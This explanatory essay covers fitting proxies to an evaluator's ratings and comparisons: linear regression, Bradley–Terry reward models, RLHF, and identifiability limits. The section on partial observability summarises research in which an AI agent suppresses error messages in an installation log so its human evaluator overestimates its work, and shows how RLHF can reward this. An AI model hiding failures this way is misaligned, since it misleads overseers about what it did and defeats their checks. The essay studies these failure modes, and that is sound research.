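# Inferring an evaluator's decision rule from ratings and comparisons, and judging whether the fitted proxy can be trusted

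## The evaluator, the fitted proxy and three things a good fit might show

People who grade, rate or choose for a living often follow rules they have never written down, and some could not write them down if asked. A researcher can still study such a rule by recording many judgments with the facts of each case, then fitting a statistical model that reproduces the judgments from the facts. Psychologists have modelled the judgments of physicians, clinical psychologists and admissions committees in this way since the 1950s. Developers of AI systems do something similar on a far larger scale when they fit a model to people's comparisons of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that score well on it. In both fields, the hard part is deciding what a close match between model and judge shows.

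An early example comes from American corn experts, who rated ears in the spring to predict the size of the crop. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study published in 1917 in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears, found that they agreed substantially with one another, and built a model of a typical expert. The model's scores correlated closely with the experts' ratings but only weakly with the actual yield. Its weights also showed that the experts overemphasized ear length. Hughes did not report how well the experts themselves predicted the crop. Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, took up the idea in a 1923 article on "what is on the corn judge's mind", as quoted in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979).

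The corn study illustrates the basic terms. The experts are the *evaluator*, the person or group whose ratings, comparisons or decisions somebody wants to model. Their *decision rule* is how they turn the features of a case into a judgment. A *cue* is a feature that the evaluator may use, such as the length of an ear, and a *weight* is the amount by which a model's score changes when one cue increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Hughes's model is a *proxy*, a fitted model that stands in for the evaluator. The *residual* is the part of the ratings that the proxy doesn't predict.

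### Fitting a proxy to ratings

For ratings the standard tool is linear regression. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the procedure for clinicians, and it begins with control over the information. Every case reaches the evaluator as the same list of cues, each expressed as a number or a category, so that the evaluator has nothing else to go on. The evaluator then rates a large number of cases. The researcher writes the predicted rating $Y'$ as a weighted sum of the cues,

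$$Y' = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_nX_n,$$

where the $X$s are the cues, the $b$s their weights and $a$ a constant. Least squares picks the values of $a$ and the $b$s that minimise the sum of the squared residuals, $\sum (Y - Y')^2$. The correlation between $Y$ and $Y'$ then measures the fit. In one of Hoffman's demonstrations two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The best weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with one judge's ratings and at 0.829 with the other's.

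Cues in real cases tend to be correlated, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose a judge estimates intelligence from a school record and ignores the father's IQ, which is on the same sheet and correlates with the school record. The father's IQ will then correlate with the judgments even though the judge didn't use it. Hoffman asked whether it would also get a regression weight, and showed that the weight is zero in the extreme case where the father's IQ correlates with the judgments only through the school record. In that case, the correlation between the father's IQ and the judgments equals the product of two other correlations, that of the judgments with the school record and that of the school record with the father's IQ. The numerator of the weight for the father's IQ is its correlation with the judgments minus this product, so the weight is zero.

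That protection depends on the school record being in the model. A researcher who recorded the father's IQ but left out the school record would get a respectable fit from a cue the judge never used. Armstrong therefore advises modellers to include every variable the expert might use, and warns that asking the expert is not enough, because an interviewer may believe she attends to job skills while a candidate's height, looks or accent sways her.

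### Fitting a proxy to comparisons

Many people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to put a calibrated number on either. For such data the usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that every item has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}.$$

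Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88.

The researcher fits the scores by maximum likelihood. For each recorded comparison, a candidate set of scores implies some probability for the choice that the evaluator actually made. Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons gives the likelihood, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the likelihood is as large as possible. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

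$$-\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)))},$$

where $y_i^+$ is the item that won comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the item that lost. With a single pair the answer has a closed form. If the evaluator prefers A to B in 73 of 100 independent comparisons, the likelihood peaks where the predicted probability is 0.73, at a score difference of $\log(73/27)$, or about 0.99. With many items the scores have to serve all the pairs at once, and a computer finds the best compromise by small steps.

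If the researcher writes the score as a weighted sum of cues plus a constant, the constant cancels and the difference $r(A)-r(B)$ becomes a weighted sum of the differences between A's cues and B's. The weights are then interpreted as in regression, except that a one-unit change in a cue shifts the log-odds of winning instead of the rating.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. This is the simplest of several limits that remain even with unlimited data. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

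The model also assumes that a single set of scores can represent the evaluator's preferences, which may not be true. No such set can represent the preferences of someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the fitting procedure returns scores anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with enough data the procedure converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the evaluator's real choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and average it over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. When the assumption fails, the fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the evaluator saw. Researchers cannot check the scores against the true reward because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out,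 nobody observes it. The data contain only orderings, which are often noisy.

### Reward models in the training of language models

A *reward model* is a proxy that outputs a numerical score, which developers use to train or select an AI system's behaviour. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes the question and the answer as input and returns a number. Developers do not give it a list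 of cues, so they do not know in advance which features of the text drive the score.

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for what the last step optimises. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the standard definitions. A *policy* is a rule that says what the system does in each situation, formally a function from situations to probabilities over actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the *return* is the total reward over a whole course of behaviour, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

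$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, three steps with a reward of 1 each give a return of 1.75. If a reward model scores one complete answer and the episode ends there, the return is that score.

RLHF dominated the field after the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains where results can be checked. Preference training largely shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, feedback from other AI systems and automatic verifiers among the sources of labels besides ordinary annotators. The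 mathematics of the fit is the same for every source. An unwritten rule matters most where no verifier exists, because preferences are then the developers' only specification.

### Three claims

People are tempted to draw three conclusions of very different strength from a close fit. The weakest is that the proxy predicts the evaluator's judgments. A stronger one is that the proxy uses the evaluator's rule, with the same cues weighted and combined in the same way. The strongest is that the proxy captures what the evaluator values on reflection, meaning what the evaluator would still stand by after seeing the rule spelled out and its consequences.

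Hoffman gave an example of how a formula can predict a judge's ratings without being the rule the judge uses. Suppose that $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ predicts the ratings from two cues, X and Y, with 95 per cent accuracy. When $X+Y$ is not negative, this expression equals $X+Y$, so addition predicts the ratings just as well. One judge could add the cues and another could use the longer formula, and their ratings would agree on every case. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because the two share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. Hoffman borrowed the term and called a model *paramorphic* if it reproduces a judge's outputs without necessarily describing the process that led to them.

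Hoffman did not regard this as a defect, because he thought a model had to predict well and yield testable consequences but did not have to resemble anything inside the judge. That seems right for his own example. The two formulas give the same rating for every possible case, so a user who wants only predictions can ignore the difference. His argument is much weaker when two rules agree on the cases collected so far but disagree on others.

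The corn experts show how a proxy could share the evaluator's rule and still miss what the evaluator cares about. Suppose Hughes's model had captured their rule exactly, including its heavy weight on ear length. The experts attended to length because they wanted a large crop. Yet Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that the length of the seed ear, like most of its other visible traits, correlated too weakly with yield to be useful in judging seed corn. The model would have repeated the experts' mistake, and experts who saw the harvest figures would have had good reason to reject both the model and their own rule.

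Doctors have made a similar error with better cues. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, experts coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. Yet the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them. If the doctors meant severity as a guide to survival, a faithful model of their ratings would have reproduced their poor way of combining the features.

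A proxy can also serve the evaluator's aims better when it departs from the evaluator's judgments. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their profiles on a personality test. According to Dawes, linear models of 26 of the 29 psychologists predicted the actual diagnosis better than the psychologists did. The usual explanation is that a model applies the judge's weights more consistently than the judge does. The three claims therefore need separate evidence, because success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others.

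### A running example

A small artificial case puts numbers on these distinctions. Take an evaluator who rates an AI system's answers, and put correctness $C$, length $L$ and the rating $J$ on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume the following:

1. The evaluator judges by correctness alone, with some noise: $J = 0.9C + e$, where $e$ is fresh on each occasion, has a variance of 0.19 and is unrelated to correctness or length.
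2. In the answers collected, longer answers tend to be more correct, and length correlates at 0.9 with correctness.

If the evaluator rates the same answers twice, the two sets of ratings correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This is the evaluator's *reliability*, which a researcher can measure without knowing the rule. Its square root, 0.9, is the correlation between a single set of ratings and the evaluator's *true score*, the average rating that each answer would receive over endless repetitions. In this example the true score is correctness on a different scale. Hoffman used the same square root to correct the correlation of 0.829 for a judge whose reliability was 0.836. Dividing 0.829 by $\sqrt{0.836}$ gives 0.907. This step assumes that the noise in the two sets of ratings is independent, so an evaluator who remembers her first ratings will look more reliable than she is.

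Length is a realistic choice for the cue that the evaluator ignores, since Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF. The example has three candidate proxies for this evaluator. The first scores each answer by correctness only, $C$. The second weights the two cues equally, $(C+L)/2$. The third scores by length only, $L$, and would rank a long wrong answer above a short right one. Only the first shares the evaluator's rule. We know this because the example stipulates it, but a researcher with only the ratings and the two cues would have to work it out.

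## What ratings and comparisons can reveal with unlimited data

With enough ratings, the researcher in the running example would discover that the evaluator ignores length. Length correlates with correctness at 0.9, not 1, so the data contain some long wrong answers and some short right ones. As the number of these answers grows, the regression weight on length approaches zero. Other questions about a rule stay open however many judgments the researcher collects. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if the data would only narrow it down to a set of alternatives. The *feasible set* contains all the reward functions or weightings compatible with the data. Finite samples add further problems, because quite different weights can fit them almost equally well, but the limits in this section would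 remain even with unlimited data.

### Linear rules

Suppose a grading form lists three cues for each answer: points for accuracy, points for clarity, and the total of the two. The weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1) then give identical scores. For example, all three give a score of 7 to an answer with 3 points for accuracy and 4 for clarity. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the weights changes no score, so the feasible set is infinite. One evaluator might add up the two subscores while another looks only at the total, and a researcher could not tell them apart from any number of correctly completed forms. A form with an arithmetic mistake would distinguish them. If it listed 3, 4 and a total of 9, the three weightings would give 7, 9 and 5.

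Comparisons depend only on the differences between the two cases. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that two sets of weights predict the same choices exactly when they give the same score difference for every pair. The weights are therefore identifiable only if the differences within pairs vary in every independent direction. A researcher who always pairs answers of equal length learns nothing about the weight on length, even if lengths vary widely from pair to pair, but would learn it from ratings of the same answers.

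Comparisons also never fix the zero point, and the constant that one can add to every score may differ between questions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. If evaluators only compare answers to the same question, a score of 3 for an answer about tax law and 1 for an answer about cooking do not show that the tax answer is better. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for a single shared zero, which is that the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. This means that one can get from any item to any other through a chain in which each item beat the next at least once. In language model training, nearly every answer is unique, so no such chains exist between individual answers. The reward model has to use the answers' features to carry scores over from similar answers.

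The unit is a further problem if the noise level is unknown. The Bradley–Terry formula takes a fixed amount of noise for granted. A more general version divides the score difference by a *temperature* $\tau$, which is high for an erratic evaluator and low for a steady one:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B))/\tau)}.$$

Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every probability the same, so the data determine only the ratio of weights to temperature. The researcher has to set the scale by convention. For example, if the fitted ratios for correctness and clarity are 3 and 1, requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.25. The researcher can conclude that correctness counts three times as much as clarity, but can't tell whether the evaluator cares a lot and chooses erratically or cares little and chooses steadily.

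### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data an evaluator with that reward would produce, given unlimited time. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, because no amount of such data could distinguish them. The feasible set is the group that contains the true reward, and an infinite feasible set is not necessarily a problem.

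The intended use is another function, $g$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every member of a group gives the same result:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The three weightings of the grading form pass this test if every form the developer wants to rank has a correct total, but fail it if some of those totals may be wrong.

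The result also depends on how strict a match the developer requires. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) distinguishes reward functions that share the same best policies from those that rank all policies the same way, which is a stricter requirement. If three policies have returns of 3, 2 and 1 under one reward function and 3, 1 and 2 under another, both functions rank the same policy first but different policies second. Training often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

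### Potential shaping

Much of the ambiguity in tasks with several steps comes from one kind of change, *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$, with zero for situations that end the task, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, a task might have a start, a middle and an end, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5. Moving from the start to the middle earns 0 and moving from the middle to the end earns 4, so this route has a return of $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. A direct route from start to end earns 1. If $\Phi$ is 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, the first step of the longer route earns $0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ and the second earns $4 - 10 = -6$. These rewards differ from the originals, but the longer route's return is still $5 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 2$, and the direct route still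 earns 1.

If $\Phi$ is also 1 at the start, both routes lose one point, and their returns are 1 and 0. Skalse describes $\Phi$ as a credit, because any behaviour that begins in a situation loses that situation's credit from its total. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. He also proves the converse, that if two reward functions give returns that differ by a constant for all courses of behaviour from a given start, the reward functions differ by potential shaping. $\Phi$ has one free value for each situation, so a task with 1,000 situations allows shaping in 1,000 independent directions.

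This freedom is harmless for a developer who only wants a good policy, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the developer learns the shaped rewards 5 and −6 and then trains a system that doesn't discount the future. The indirect route would earn −1 and the direct route 1, although under the true reward the indirect route would earn 4 and the direct route 1.

### What each kind of feedback determines

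Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for several kinds of feedback. They assume a finite number of situations, a known discount factor, and an evaluator who judges by return. A *trajectory* is a whole course of behaviour from a starting situation $s_0$, and a *fragment* is any stretch of behaviour, including a single step or none. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns, with a known noise level, while noiseless comparisons always favour the higher return. In the table, $R'$ is any reward function in the same group as the true reward $R$, and $G'$ and $G$ are the corresponding returns. In every row, the reward can also take any value on steps that cannot happen, because the feedback never covers them.

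| Feedback | What stays open | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of trajectories (Theorem 3.7) | Shaping with no credit at the start | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, $\Phi(s_0)=0$, so $G'=G$ |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (3.8) | Nothing | $R' = R$ |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories (3.9) | Shaping with the same credit $k$ at every start | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, $\Phi(s_0)=k$, so $G' = G - k$ |
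| Noiseless comparisons of fragments (3.10) | At least the unit; at most any change that preserves order and zero | At least $R' = cR$ with $c>0$; at most $R' = m(R)$ with $m$ increasing and $m(0)=0$ |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories (3.11) | At least the unit and shaping with the same credit at every start | At least $G' = cG - k$ with $c>0$ |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories (3.12) | The unit and shaping with the same credit at every start | Exactly $G' = cG - k$ with $c>0$ |

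The result for noisy comparisons of fragments is surprisingly strong, and its proof shows where the strength comes from. The evaluator compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. If she prefers the step with probability $p$, and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, then

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the evaluator prefers a step to the empty fragment in 88 per cent of repeated trials, the step's reward is about 2. The empty fragment supplies the zero point that comparisons otherwise lack. But it is odd to ask a person whether one move is better than nothing having happened. If she compares only whole trajectories, the researcher can find how much each return differs from that of a reference trajectory but not the reference's own return, so the returns are known only up to an additive constant $k$.

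How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about the sizes of rewards depends on which combinations of rewards the task allows. In one proof, only the first step earns a reward. Any positive reward for that step produces the same ordering of fragments, so the evaluator might value it at 1 or at 1,000. Another proof has a single situation with two actions, which earn 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the smaller reward twice also gives $1+\gamma$, so the evaluator is indifferent between that and taking the larger reward once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only their unit remains unknown.

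### Why noise can be informative

An evaluator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Suppose one evaluator assigns three outcomes the values (0, 1, 1.5) and another assigns them (0, 1, 10). If neither makes mistakes, they choose the same outcome from every pair, so these choices can't tell them apart. But they disagree about gambles. An even chance of the worst and the best outcome is worth 0.75 to the first evaluator, who would rather have the middle outcome for certain, and 5 to the second, who would gamble.

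If both evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, each prefers the middle outcome to the worst about 73 per cent of the time. The evaluator with the values (0, 1, 1.5) prefers the best outcome to the middle one only about 62 per cent of the time, because their values are close, while the evaluator with the values (0, 1, 10) almost always prefers the best. How often an evaluator mistakenly chooses the lower-valued outcome therefore measures the distance between the two values, but the researcher needs to present the same pair many times to find that rate.

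This only works if mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, in the way the formula assumes. Suppose instead that both evaluators get distracted in one choice out of ten and pick the worse outcome, whatever the pair. Both then choose the better outcome 90 per cent of the time in every pair, so their data are identical again. A Bradley–Terry model still returns precise scores, about (0, 1.63, 3.27) for both evaluators if each pair appears equally often. The middle score is exactly halfway between the other two, so the model wrongly predicts that both evaluators are indifferent between the sure thing and the gamble.

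*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. It models an evaluator who attends more closely to some pairs than to others and who has defaults, meaning choices she tends to make regardless of value. If she chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, their values could differ by 1 with full attention, by 2 with half the attention, or not at all with a default that favours A. For any candidate values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data perfectly. Even without defaults, any values that rank the options correctly will fit if attention may vary freely from pair to pair. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because all these explanations predict the same choices.

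Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of differences in value without relying on the evaluator's mistakes. The researcher offers a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, and looks for the $p$ at which the evaluator is indifferent. If the worst, middle and best outcomes have values (0, 1, 1.5), this happens at about 0.67, and with (0, 1, 10) it happens at 0.1. The method assumes that the evaluator ranks gambles by their expected return. Someone who dislikes risk would demand a higher $p$ and would seem to value the best outcome less than she does.

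How much of this matters depends on how the result will be used. Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment, most of these kinds of feedback, including exact returns and noisy comparisons, are enough to compute a best policy. The exception is noiseless comparisons when outcomes depend on chance, because choosing between a safe action and a risky one requires knowing more than the order of the outcomes.

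### Moving to another environment

A reward function that works in the environment where a developer learned it may fail in another. This can happen when a researcher tries to infer what an evaluator wants from her decisions. She chooses an action before she knows what will follow, so her choice depends on the average reward over the situations that may come next. Suppose an action leads to one of two situations with equal probability and truly earns 1 in either case. A reward function that assigns 11 to one situation and −9 to the other gives the same average, so no record of her decisions would distinguish it from the true one. If the probabilities shift to 60 and 40 per cent in a new environment, the wrong function gives the action a value of 3, or −1 if they shift the other way, although the true value is still 1.

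Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution* and prove that it can change expected rewards in a new environment by any amount. Whatever the true reward function, if the probabilities of what follows an action differ between the original environment and the new one, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives that action any expected reward one chooses in the new environment. A shift in probability from 50 to 51 per cent is enough if the rewards for the two outcomes are far enough apart. The theorem covers every kind of data computable from the *Q-function*, which gives the expected return of taking an action in a situation and then following a given policy. This includes perfect knowledge of what an ideal or slightly noisy decision-maker would do in every situation.

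The proof requires a reward that may vary with the next situation. If we assume the reward depends only on the current situation and the action, there is nothing to redistribute and the problem disappears. This assumption removes a lot of freedom. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a reward function that may vary with the next situation consists of 300 numbers, and by Skalse's count redistribution can change them in 270 independent directions. But the assumption may not hold. A doctor, for example, may well care whether the patient recovered as well as which drug she prescribed.

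Ratings and comparisons of trajectories are safer in this respect, because the evaluator judges what actually followed, so her judgments reflect differences in reward that depend on the next situation. But these data don't constrain the reward for steps that were impossible in the original environment, and a new environment may allow those steps.

### Preferences by summed reward or by regret

These theorems assume that an evaluator compares fragments by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 until the system reaches a goal. Two fragments of two steps each have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that an evaluator is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one moves toward the goal and the other moves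 away from it.

They propose that evaluators go by a fragment's *regret*, the expected return lost through decisions in it that fall short of the best ones. If chance plays no role, the regret of a fragment is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. Suppose both fragments begin five steps from the goal. The one that heads for the goal ends three steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The one that heads away ends seven steps from the goal and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Putting these numbers into the logistic formula gives a 98 per cent chance of preferring the fragment that heads for the goal. Where chance matters, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected value with that of the best action, so a sound decision has no regret even if it turns out badly.

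A preference model is identifiable if unlimited preferences lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This is a weaker requirement than finding the true reward. The regret model is identifiable with or without noise. A fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the evaluator ranks optimal fragments highest. The researcher can use these fragments to identify the optimal actions in each situation, which determine the best policies.

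If an evaluator compares summed rewards, even unlimited noiseless comparisons can fail to reveal the best action. In one example, the system chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to earn 11 or −10. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win is 9 instead of 11, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. The evaluator ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss third in both cases, so the researcher can't tell which action to recommend. An evaluator who goes by regret gives different answers in the two cases. When the win is 11, she prefers the risky action even if it ends in a loss, and when the win is 9, she prefers the safe action even to a win.

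Noise would solve the problem in this counterexample but not in the following one. If the two fragments in each pair have equal length and there is no discounting, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and never affects a choice. Yet in the task where each step costs 1, adding 2 turns the cost into a gain of 1 and makes it best never to reach the goal. This is consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely, because Skalse and colleagues allow the evaluator to compare one step with none, which reveals the constant. Knox and colleagues assume pairs of equal length.

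The proof doesn't show that people judge by regret, and a developer can't choose whether they do. To test this, Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online for their preferences about a simulated delivery task, in which the system earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that fitted human preferences better. But the regret model requires evaluators who can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible in a field they know little about. The choice of model may not matter for a pair of complete answers to the same question, because the two models give the same probabilities when two fragments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

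### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may also lack the information she needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software and a person who judges its work from a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the person can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

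In their model the evaluator sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief about what really happened. She then compares the returns she expects under her beliefs:

$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\left[(\mathbf{B}G)(o)-(\mathbf{B}G)(o')\right]\right)}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains her beliefs, and $(\mathbf{B}G)(o)$ is the average return over everything she thinks could lie behind $o$, weighted by how likely she finds it. Ordinary RLHF treats these expectations as the true returns, so it rewards whatever looks good to her. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy this favours is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to her, the favoured policy shows *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better than the best policy would and leads her to overestimate it more, as when an agent suppresses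 error messages. In overjustification, the system sacrifices real return to stop her from underestimating it, as when an agent fills the log with details the user would rather not see, just to prove that an installation worked. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but it is not always enough. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. If the true returns are 6 without suppression and 4 with it, the developer can infer only their average, 5, from her choices. Returns of 0 without suppression and 10 with it have the same average, and a system trained on them would learn to suppress messages even though the developer modelled her beliefs correctly.

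The general theorem says that a return function $\tilde G$ is compatible with the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant. A change $G'$ lies in $\ker \mathbf{B}$, the kernel of the belief matrix, if it averages to zero for every observation under the evaluator's beliefs. It lies in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ if some reward function, summed over situations, could produce it. When the evaluator sees everything, only the constant remains ambiguous. Unlike potential shaping, adding such a $G'$ can change the best policy, because the feedback lacks information about what the evaluator wants.

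In the example of the overfull log, only the constant remains ambiguous. The evaluator's feedback would not reveal some other changes in return, but no reward function could produce them. Lang and colleagues ran four small experiments with simulated evaluators. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory predicted a remaining ambiguity in the experiment where this version failed and in one where it succeeded, a success they attributed to luck. In practice, a developer would have to estimate these beliefs, which differ from person to person. Small errors in the estimate do only limited damage if no ambiguity remains.

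### What ratings add

Ratings can supply the zero point and the unit that comparisons lack. They also let the researcher compare answers to different questions. Averaging many ratings of the same answer recovers the evaluator's true score as long as the errors average to zero, whatever their distribution. With comparisons, the researcher can infer the distance between two scores only by assuming how the evaluator's mistakes depend on that distance.

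A few absolute judgments may be enough to settle what comparisons leave open. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has both a mean score and a standard deviation, so opinions can be more divided on some answers than on others. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the means or the common scale of the means and standard deviations. Judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds determine both. Suppose the developer sets the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and for "excellent" at 1, and the scores follow a normal distribution. If an answer is judged acceptable 84 per cent of the time and excellent 50 per cent of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69 and 50 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

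People use rating scales differently. One evaluator may give three answers 2, 4 and 6 points where another gives them 5, 6 and 7. The second may see smaller differences between the answers, or may see the same differences but avoid the ends of the scale, and the ratings alone don't show which. Pooling their ratings makes this worse. Suppose neither evaluator cares about length, but the more generous one happens to receive the longer answers. A model fitted to all the ratings will give length a positive weight. Fitting a separate constant for each evaluator corrects this if each rates answers of varying length. If one sees only long answers of equal length and the other only short ones, no analysis of the ratings can separate generosity from a liking for length. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers, so her generosity affects both equally.

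An evaluator may also stretch one part of the scale and compress another. If she rates three outcomes 1, 2 and 3 only to show their order, her values could be (0, 1, 1.5) or (0, 1, 10), and her ratings reveal no more than noiseless comparisons would. Fixed thresholds help only if every evaluator sets them in the same place. A strict evaluator who sets both thresholds one point higher makes every answer she judges look one point worse.

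## Different weightings that fit the same judgments

The researcher in the running example would learn from unlimited ratings that the evaluator ignores length, but may not be able to tell from a limited number, because proxies that reward length give almost the same scores as the right one. The proxy that uses only correctness correlates with the ratings at 0.90, the one that weights correctness and length equally at 0.88, and the one that uses only length at 0.81.

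### When two weightings give similar scores

How closely two weightings agree depends on the correlations between the cues as well as on the weights. Put every cue on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, write the two sets of weights as columns $w$ and $a$, and let $R$ be the table of correlations between the cues. The two sets of scores then correlate at

$$\frac{w'Ra}{\sqrt{w'Rw \cdot a'Ra}}.$$

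The numerator multiplies each weight in $w$ by each weight in $a$ and by the correlation between their cues, then adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the two scores' standard deviations.

Suppose one person gives five standardized cues the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them the same weights in reverse. If the cues are independent, the covariance between the two people's scores is $5+8+9+8+5=35$ and each person's scores have a variance of 55, so the correlation is $35/55$, or 0.64. If every pair of cues correlates at 0.5, the covariance rises to 130 and the variances to 140, so the correlation is 0.93. With cues this correlated, the two people would rank most cases alike even though they order the cues' importance in opposite ways.

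Two cues are enough to produce the effect. Dawes notes that $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ correlate at 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. The same calculation gives 0.93 if $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5, and 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5. Weights matter most when cases that score well on one cue tend to score badly on another.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains why small errors in the weights also reduce the variance explained only slightly. If $\gamma$ is the column of differences between the weights in use and the best ones, the share of variance lost is $\gamma'R\gamma$. With one cue, this is the square of the error. If the best weight is 0.9, the cue accounts for 81 per cent of the variance, and a weight of 0.8 or 1.0 loses one percentage point. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a phrase he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards.

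### Fungible weights

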